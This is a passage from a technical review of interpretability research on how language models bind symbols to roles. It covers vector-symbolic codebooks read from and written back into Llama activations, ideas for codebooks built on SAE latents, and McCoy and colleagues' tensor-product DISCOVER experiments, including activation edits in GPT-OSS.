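Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025), in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations*, do use a language model's activations, and they also send the result back into the model. Dhanraj (2025), in *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models*, gives the details. For the question "What is 842 mod 910?" (the remainder when 842 is divided by 910), the system works with a vector of 2,048 entries:

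**n1** ⊛ (**hundreds** ⊛ **8** + **tens** ⊛ **4** + **ones** ⊛ **2**) + **n2** ⊛ (**hundreds** ⊛ **9** + **tens** ⊛ **1** + **ones** ⊛ **0**) + **type** ⊛ **modulo**

The sign ⊛ stands for circular convolution, another way of binding two vectors into one of the same length. The codebook is only partly random, because **3** is three copies of the vector for 1 bound together, which builds in the order of the digits.

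1. A linear encoder maps the last token's activation, just before layer 17 of Llama 3.1-8B, to this vector.
2. The system unbinds **type** and compares the result with the eight kinds of problem it knows. If no match reaches 0.8, it leaves the model alone.
3. Otherwise it unbinds the digits and passes them to an ordinary Python function, which computes the answer.
4. A linear decoder turns the answer's vector into an activation. The system averages this with the original one, and the model continues from there.

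The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. The baselines are the unaided model, the model instructed to reason step by step, and a version fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

| Problem | With codebook | Unaided | Step by step | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo | 98.7 | 53.5 | 69.7 | 51.5 |
| Multiplication | 95.6 | 1.1 | 25.3 | 4.5 |
| Greatest common divisor | 94.2 | 62.6 | 93.2 | 74.5 |
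| Least common multiple | 87.3 | 2.5 | 10.8 | 2.0 |
| Square, then modulo | 58.9 | 7.0 | 32.7 | 5.5 |
| Bitwise AND | 91.2 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| Bitwise XOR | 99.4 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Bitwise OR | 97.6 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Addition (not in training) | 98.2 | 100.0 | 78.8 | 46.5 |
| Integer division (not in training) | 97.4 | 95.2 | 94.3 | 72.0 |

Dhanraj and Eliasmith report that their system solved 15.4 times as many problems as step-by-step reasoning and LoRA. That figure is an average of ratios, and it is dominated by a few problems on which a baseline scored near zero, such as XOR, where the accuracies were 99.4% and 1.1%. Average accuracy on the eight trained problems is 90% with the codebook, 31% with step-by-step reasoning and 21% with LoRA, so the system solved about three to four times as many. All the results come from single runs.

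The comparison is also largely between a model that can call Python functions to calculate the answer and models that cannot. Dhanraj doesn't report the control needed to measure what the codebook contributes, in which ordinary classifiers would read the digits, call the same Python functions and feed the answer to a similar decoder.

For reading, at least, the codebook adds little in principle. Write the encoder as a matrix W and the activation as a vector a. The score for a digit **c** in a role **r** is the dot product of **c** with the unbound output, which equals

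(Wᵀ(**r** ⊛ **c**)) · a

This is just a linear probe on the activation. Researchers could directly train all 68 such probes, one for each of ten digits in each of six places and one for each of eight kinds of problem. The VSA's advantage is that a single vector holds all the results in a form that other programs can query and extend.

The experiment provides better evidence than the Hyperdimensional Probe that the information comes from the language model. There are a million pairs of three-digit numbers and at most 20,000 training examples, so nearly every test pair is new. The encoder still misread only 0.5% to 1.2% of digits, depending on their place. It can't have memorized these pairs, as an encoder might with **mexico** and **peso**. But the digits are in the prompt, so this shows only that the model carries its inputs to the last token, not that the encoder can retrieve an answer the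 model has computed.

### What the return path adds

Multiplication accuracy rises from 1% to 96%, so the model's later layers respond to what the decoder writes, which a probe that only reads activations can't show.

The model may not normally represent answers in the same way. Dhanraj and Eliasmith first trained the decoder to reconstruct activations from their codebook vectors. They then trained it further to make the correct answer more likely, because those activations represent the question. The decoder could have learned to push the model toward the right token along a direction the model never uses for arithmetic.

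A more revealing experiment would edit the question. Using an encoder and decoder trained only to translate to and from activations, one could change the 4 to a 5 in the vector for "842 plus 103", a sum that Llama can do unaided. If the model then answered 955 instead of 945, it would be using the digit decoded with the codebook.

The codebook's contribution is easier to see in the decision about when to intervene. A modulo question scored 1.03 for **modulo** and at most 0.07 for any other type. An integer division question, which the system had no function for, scored 0.57 for its best match, below the threshold of 0.8. No test question on subjects such as history and ethics reached the threshold either. But an ordinary classifier with a confidence threshold might do as well.

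In *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding* (2026), Dhanraj and Eliasmith replace the linear encoder with a small transformer that reads the activations of all tokens. With little training data and varied wording, the transformer encoder averaged 93.1% accuracy, against 53.6% for the linear encoder. The thesis reports the same figures. In the thesis, the new encoder worked best at layer 2, before the language model had done much processing, so the encoder itself does much of the digit collection. This makes the system more accurate, but also makes its success weaker evidence about how Llama organises the problem.

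Dhanraj also tested a system that writes to the model without reading from it. In the game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24, the system encoded the model's failed guesses as nested bindings and fed them back through a decoder. After training on about 200 problems, the model earned more reward than an untrained copy that guessed ten times. Either the extra training or the memory of failed guesses could explain the gain, and Dhanraj calls the result preliminary.

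### A codebook for SAE latents

A closer counterpart to the vision system would use an SAE's latents as the learned parts. A limited search of preprints and the web on 6 December 2026 found no study that assigns random vectors to a language model's SAE latents or binds such latents together. Bronzini and colleagues trained SAEs only as a comparison for their probe. Dhanraj lists as future work a related method that would discover VSA structures in activations without labels, as SAEs discover features.

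Such a system would be simple to build. Give each latent j a random vector **b**(j) and each token position t a vector **p**(t). If z_j(t) is the latent's value at that position, a passage becomes

S = Σ z_j(t) · **p**(t) ⊙ **b**(j)

This formula is the same as the one for images, except that latents replace parts. Unbinding **p**(t) would recover the latents active at token t, and unbinding **b**(j) would recover the tokens at which latent j is active. Other role vectors could mark the layer or the speaker.

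Storing active latents as a sum of random vectors would be wasteful. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses SAEs with 16,384 latents at each of a model's 26 layers. With that many entries, the halfway-threshold rule requires about 78 dimensions for every vector in the sum, even if all have equal strength. A token with 100 active latents would need about 7,800 dimensions, and a 500-token answer would need about 3.9 million. Listing the position, index and strength of each of the answer's 50,000 active latents takes 150,000 numbers and causes no interference.

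Latents that are active on a large share of tokens would cause two problems in a sum over a passage. They would add interference at almost every token, and they would make unrelated passages look alike, much as shared pixels do for images. Dropping them would solve both problems but discard information that the model uses. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many of these latents have real functions, such as tracking position.

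Any gain would have to come from computing with the vectors. If patterns of latents recur across several tokens, a resonator could search for a pattern and its position together. A computer can directly check all 25,000 combinations of 50 patterns and 500 positions, so the method would become useful only with more factors. It would also need patterns that stay the same at different positions, but a transformer's activations depend on all the preceding text.

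A second possible gain is that researchers could edit activations without training another decoder. The SAE's decoder already converts latents into activations, so a researcher could change a latent in the structure, recover the list and rebuild the activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* computes the SAE's reconstruction error on the original input and adds it back unchanged, so that the model behaves normally until somebody edits a latent.

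The symbols would still need names. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a supervised loss that ties each concept on a preset list to its own latent. The paper calls this a binding loss, but it is unrelated to binding in VSAs. Combining AlignSAE with a random codebook would give named symbols and a direct way to steer the model, but would require choosing the concepts in advance.

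A random codebook would also erase relationships between atoms. Sun and colleagues found that dense latents often come in pairs whose atoms point in opposite directions. Random vectors would make the paired latents look unrelated. They would do the same to the narrow latents that a wide SAE produces by splitting a broad one, so two passages on the same subject could get very different codes. The SAE's errors, such as absorption, would carry over into the codebook unchanged.

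Perhaps the most serious risk is that the designer would choose bindings that the model does not use. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* examines a two-layer transformer trained to retrieve facts such as "Alice lives in Paris". For each fact, the first layer writes an address, which is roughly the sum of a vector for the entity and one for the relation, and stores the answer separately. The second layer finds the answer by matching addresses. A codebook that multiplied latents by position vectors would impose a different scheme, and if the SAE had no latents for the addresses, unbinding could not recover them.

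## Learned vectors combined by fixed binding rules

A researcher who doesn't know which bindings a model uses can guess a rule and test whether any vectors combined by that rule reproduce the model's activations. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* for networks ranging from small ones that reverse lists of letters to GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI. When they replaced a network's activations with sums of bound pairs, the network usually still gave the right answers. The strength of this evidence depends on what else would have fit equally well.

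### The binding problem

A plain sum of word vectors is the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the need to record which element goes where. The problem also arises in arithmetic, where 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4, and in logic and computer code.

A plain sum can avoid the problem by using separate vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". An SAE would have to do this, because its reconstructions are unstructured sums of atoms. The number of vectors then grows with the number of words times the number of positions, and nothing connects the two vectors for cats. McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to work this way, but they have to rule it out.

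Wattenberg and Viégas, in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), sort most of the proposed solutions into three classes, which bind vectors with matrices, with tensors, or through references across tokens. Tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987, use tensors. Each filler (here a word) and each role (its position) has its own vector, and the whole structure becomes

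h = W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

Here f ⊗ r is the table of products of every entry of the filler f with every entry of its role r. The formula adds up these tables. The matrix W maps the sum to a vector as long as the model's activation, and b is a constant offset.

For example, let **cats** = (2, 1), **dogs** = (1, 3), **subject** = (1, 0) and **object** = (1, 1), and leave out the verb. In the tables below, a semicolon separates the rows. "Cats chase dogs" gives

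**cats** ⊗ **subject** + **dogs** ⊗ **object** = [2 0; 1 0] + [1 1; 3 3] = [3 1; 4 3]

and "dogs chase cats" gives [3 2; 4 1]. The plain sum of the two words is (3, 4) in both cases, but the tables differ. Multiplying the first table by (0, 1) returns its second column, (1, 3), which is **dogs**, the object. Multiplying it by (1, −1) subtracts the second column from the first and returns (2, 1), which is **cats**, the subject. Both readings are exact, even though the two role vectors overlap.

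A VSA compresses this table to keep its vectors short. Multiplying entry by entry, as in the bipolar scheme, keeps only the diagonal, which is (3, 3) for "cats chase dogs" and (3, 1) for the reverse. Since W can pick out the diagonal, this binding is a special case of the formula, and McCoy and colleagues point out that the same holds for all the major VSAs. *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures* (Hiratani and Sompolinsky, 2022) describes a family of binding rules, the simplest of which is entry-by-entry multiplication. The rule that uses octonions, a kind of eight-dimensional number, allowed the most accurate unbinding. If the formula fits a network, that is evidence for multiplicative binding in general but not for any particular version of it.

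### Fitting the vectors and replacing the activations

McCoy and three coauthors introduced the method in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), for recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. The 2026 paper calls it DISCOVER and extends it to other kinds of network. It has four steps:

1. Choose the fillers and roles that the network might represent.
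2. Run many inputs through the trained network, and fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's activations.
3. On new inputs, replace the activations with the formula's output.
4. Count how often the rest of the network still produces a completely correct answer.

The Hyperdimensional Probe works in the opposite direction, from activations to symbols. It succeeds if the information it looks for is anywhere in the activation. DISCOVER's task is much harder because it has to supply everything the rest of the network needs.

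For the small networks, the fillers were letters, and McCoy and colleagues tried five sets of roles:

| Role scheme | Roles of the letters in Q M Z C | Possible roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | First, second, third, fourth | 6 |
| Right-to-left | Fourth-to-last, third-to-last, second-to-last, last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | Position from the left and from the right | 21 |
| Wickelroles | The letters on either side | 729 |
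| Bag of words | The same role for every letter | 1 |

They trained four types of network to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters, with ten copies for each of the 12 combinations of network type and task. One type was a Transformer whose decoder could see only a single vector, so that vector had to hold the whole list. With bidirectional roles, this network still reversed 97.3% of lists correctly after the replacement. Average accuracy was above 99% in the other 11 combinations.

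These results are more convincing because how well the formula fits a network depends on which roles the researcher chooses. Left-to-right roles generally fitted copying networks better, right-to-left roles fitted reversing networks better, and neither was enough for most interleaving networks. The bag of words did badly on all three tasks but worked reasonably well for networks that sorted letters alphabetically, a task in which the order of the input doesn't matter.

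### Sentence-final periods in seven language models

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the final period, where earlier studies had found information about the preceding text. They took it from five layers in each of seven models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27b. They trained a separate six-layer Transformer to reconstruct the text from the period's vector, and tested whether it could also do so from DISCOVER's approximation of that vector.

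For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder reconstructed every sentence from either the real vector or its approximation. The approximations with bidirectional roles worked about as well as the real vectors for lists of three to five nouns, and often much better for sentences with varied syntax. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder reconstructed 71% of sentences from the real vectors and 96% from the approximations.

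McCoy and colleagues conclude that language models follow a symbolic scheme imperfectly, and that the formula carries out the same scheme without noise. A more mundane explanation is that the formula receives the correct words and positions as input, so its output contains them even if the model has lost some by the time it reaches the period. McCoy and colleagues accept a more general limit: a good fit indicates that the formula covers what the network encodes, but the network may encode less. For example, bidirectional roles can imitate a network that only tracks positions from the left.

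For these varied sentences, bidirectional roles also beat roles that gave each word's grammatical position, even when the decoder had to produce a parse tree instead of the sentence. The periods therefore seem to hold mainly word order, and the decoder probably does the parsing.

The formula can give a correct reconstruction without accounting for the whole activation. Zhang and McCoy fitted it to the final-layer period vectors of three language models, using sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". It explained 64% of the variance for OLMo-2-13B, 71% for Qwen3-8B and 74% for GPT-OSS-20b, compared with 90% to 94% for three models that specialise in sentence embeddings. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models' figures are lower because their period vectors were not trained to summarise sentences.

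Only three words vary in these sentences, and the formula has enough free parameters to give each word its own vector in each position. Apart from the effect of imperfect training, the unexplained 26% to 36% should therefore come from interactions between words, which a sum of separate contributions cannot represent.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

The period experiments measure what a new decoder can read, but the language model may not use the same information. McCoy and colleagues therefore also replaced activations inside GPT-OSS while it worked on six tasks: short arithmetic expressions, syllogisms, predicting the output of Python functions, and three ways of rewriting English sentences (into the passive, into the present tense, and as questions). They replaced the vector at all 25 layers for every token that varied between prompts, then let the model write its answer.

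The most successful roles were based on the assumption that each token's vector holds that token and all earlier ones. Each role combined the position of the token being represented with the position of the token whose vector held it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" would contain **spy** in the role "subject noun, as represented at the verb". With these roles, the model's accuracy stayed very close to normal on every task, and the largest gap was 2.36%, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each token's vector held only that token did worse, which suggests that GPT-OSS combines several pieces of information in one vector.

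GPT-OSS still computed its own activations for the tokens of its answer. To solve 7 + −6 × 3, it may normally compute the product, −18, while reading the expression. A sum of contributions from separate digits couldn't contain that product, but the model could calculate it from the digits after the replacement. The experiment therefore shows that the formula preserves what GPT-OSS needs to solve the problem, but not that it captures the intermediate steps the model normally takes.

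### Moving a word to another position

Because the formula is a sum, a researcher can subtract one pair and add another. To change Q M Z to Q M U, McCoy and colleagues subtract the fitted contribution of Z in third position from the network's real activation and add that of U. If the network reverses lists, it should now output U M Q. These edits worked almost perfectly in the small networks.

In GPT-OSS, they could also change a word's role. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as an adjective of the object and added it as an adjective of the subject. The model then behaved as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". This required editing every token whose vector should contain the word, at every layer. The table gives success rates for some of the 31 types of edit, with 100 trials for each type.

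| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change an element of a list in Python code | 99% |
| Change a number in an arithmetic expression | 98% |
| Swap two numbers in an expression | 98% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98% |
| Move a prepositional phrase | 89% |
| Move a relative clause | 96% |
| Average of all 31 types | 90% |

The average is below nearly all of these examples, so some of the other types must have worked considerably less well.

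McCoy and colleagues checked whether the edits depended on grammar or only on word order. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", making "popular" describe the librarian moves it from the fifth word to the eighth. It moves the same way in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", but the grammatical change is different. If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence should work on the other. For pairs like this in the present-tense task, the matching edit always worked and the mismatched one never did. For some sentences with relative clauses, mismatched edits worked up to 61% of the time, so word order probably explains part of the effect there.

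They also tried editing only the target word's vectors. This was usually enough to replace a word, but it worked much less often for moving one. GPT-OSS seems to spread information about structure over many tokens, so editing an SAE latent at a single token might miss most of it.

These interventions give better evidence of use than the Hyperdimensional Probe does, but their results depend on how well the formula fits the activations. If it approximates the activations for both sentences well, adding the difference between its two approximations to one sentence's activation gives something close to the other's. The model should then respond as if it had read the other sentence, whatever scheme it uses internally. In three language models, Zhang and McCoy's edits had almost exactly the same effect as inserting the real activations from the other sentence, with a correlation above 0.999 across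 layers and tokens. The edits confirm that the models depend on what the formula captures, but they don't show that the models have a reusable vector for "subject".

### A good fit without binding

The experiments on simple sentences used 80 nouns and 16 verbs, and each filler vector had 100 entries. Because there were fewer words than entries, the formula can give "cats as subject" and "cats as object" completely unrelated vectors. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that DISCOVER can find such solutions. A good fit to familiar pairs therefore shows only that the contributions of separate words add up.

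They demonstrated this with an artificial encoder that gave each letter in each position its own random vector and summed these vectors. They froze the encoder and trained a decoder to reproduce lists from its output. DISCOVER fitted the encoder well even though the encoder used no binding.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, ran a similar control on a model of the board game Othello. Their probe treats the 64 squares as roles and the contents of a square (my stone, your stone or empty) as fillers. It read the board from the model's activations with 99% accuracy. It also reached 99% when they replaced each activation with a sum of 64 random vectors, one for each combination of a square and its contents.

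The probe's learned vectors for the squares were more informative than its accuracy. When the probe was trained on the real model, about 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to adjacent squares. The distance between two squares explained 54% of the variance in the similarity of their vectors, compared with 24% for the random encoding. Lee and colleagues still decline to say that the model itself represents the board as a tensor product.

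McCoy and colleagues fitted the filler vectors in every experiment, so neither control tests random filler vectors on a trained network. For the simple sentences, that test would be uninformative. Any 96 random vectors with 100 entries are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear map can turn them into any other set of 96 vectors, and W can include that map. A random codebook with a trained W should therefore fit exactly as well as learned fillers if training finds the right W. In this setting, DISCOVER is equivalent to the Hyperdimensional Probe in reverse, with a random codebook and a learned map from the codebook to the activations.

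Learning the filler vectors can matter only if they have too few dimensions to keep all the symbols independent, or if the formula has to predict pairs that were missing from its training data.

### Pairs that the formula has not seen

Suppose DISCOVER is fitted without any examples of C in third place. If a network gives each pair of letter and position an unrelated vector, the vector for this pair can't be worked out from the other data. If the network combines a vector for C with one for third place, the formula can work it out from examples of C in other places and other letters in third place. To test this, McCoy and colleagues withheld selected pairs when fitting DISCOVER. They didn't withhold these pairs from the networks, so the test measures how the networks represent familiar combinations, not how they handle new ones.

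The baseline is a decoder that reads all the familiar pairs correctly and guesses how to match the remaining items to the remaining places. With n unseen pairs, it is right 1/n! of the time. DISCOVER failed this test completely on the artificial encoder without binding, but passed on an encoder built as a tensor product.

Most trained networks passed, although the fit often needed a penalty that pushes the formula to use fewer dimensions, so that it can't store every pair separately. McCoy and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using one set of withheld pairs and ran the final test on another. With five unseen pairs, the penalty raised accuracy on the periods of three language models from 0% to between 86% and 90%. The next table gives the corresponding figures for GPT-OSS with two unseen pairs, where guessing gives 50%. All these figures come from the pairs used to choose the penalty's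 strength.

| Task | Without penalty | With best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8% | 43% |
| Syllogisms | 79% | 94% |
| Predicting code output | 93% | 100% |
| Passive sentences | 100% | 100% |
| Present tense | 100% | 100% |
| Questions | 100% | 100% |

Arithmetic and the small Transformer that interleaved letters also failed to clearly beat the baseline in the final test. The arithmetic result is consistent with numbers interacting in ways that a sum of separate pairs cannot capture, but McCoy and colleagues did not test this explanation.

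For the other tasks, this is the best evidence that language models bind fillers to roles systematically. The penalty doesn't account for it, because DISCOVER still failed on the artificial encoder without binding. But the model could also store some pairs as separate concepts, a possibility McCoy and colleagues leave open. A random-filler control would also be most useful here. With fixed, nearly orthogonal fillers and roles, the formula should have very little basis for predicting a new pair, so a large advantage for learned vectors would show that they capture something shared between positions.

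### Who chooses the roles

The researcher has to supply the roles, and a scheme with more roles has more parameters to fit. In five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, the best scheme also had the most roles. McCoy and colleagues reply that larger schemes often lose:

- For the letter lists, 21 bidirectional roles beat 729 Wickelroles in every setting.
- For the noun lists, 12 bidirectional roles beat 301 roles that identified each word by the one before it.
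- For syllogisms, 1,772 roles specific to the task beat 1,956 bidirectional roles.

The first two comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. Larger schemes also have fewer examples of each pair, so the larger scheme may have failed for lack of data. If the three list lengths were equally common, a given noun directly followed another given noun only about three times in the 100,000 training lists. Left-to-right and right-to-left roles make a fairer comparison because they are equally numerous. They often produced very different results, in line with the task the network had learned. The syllogisms are also good evidence, since the two schemes are nearly the same size.

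Another limitation is that every text came from a template or a small grammar. McCoy and colleagues chose such texts so that they would know which fillers and roles to expect and could focus on how the model represents them. Nobody has a complete list of roles for ordinary prose, and many of its features, such as sarcasm or a tendency to give bad advice, have no obvious filler and position. Soulos and colleagues showed in 2020 that a recurrent network's roles can be learned from its activations, but McCoy and colleagues did not apply that method to language models.

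### Sparse autoencoders on the same activations

Zhang and McCoy compared the approach with SAEs on sentences from a single template. They fitted the tensor product formula, then used it to build an SAE with one latent for each pair, such as "actor as subject". They also trained a TopK SAE without labels and another SAE with labels for the same pairs. The quality score is the probability that the latent for a pair is more active when the pair is present than when it is absent, so guessing gives 50%.

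| Model | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, constructed | Quality, TopK | Quality, with labels | Quality, constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.99 | 0.97 | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.98 | 0.92 | 81% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 0.99 | 94% | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 94% | 100% | 99% |
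| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.99 | 0.98 | 98% | 99% | 100% |

The constructed SAE has better latents than the TopK SAE on every model, but it was given the words and their positions. The SAE with labels was given the same information and did about as well, so the labels, rather than the binding rule, seem to account for most of the difference in quality.

The constructed SAE explains 0.98 of the variance in OLMo-2 activations, while the formula it comes from explains only 0.64 in the same kind of activation. The SAE receives the real activation and can adjust the strength of each latent to match it, but the formula receives only the three words. The SAE's explained variance therefore doesn't measure how much of the activation the words and their positions explain.

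The binding rule connects latents that involve the same word. An ordinary SAE may have one latent for "actor as subject" and another for "actor as object", but nothing in the SAE indicates that both involve "actor". The binding rule builds both from one vector for "actor", and can predict a latent for a word-role pair that no training sentence contained. An SAE trained on the same sentences cannot do this, but it doesn't require grammatical roles to be specified in advance.
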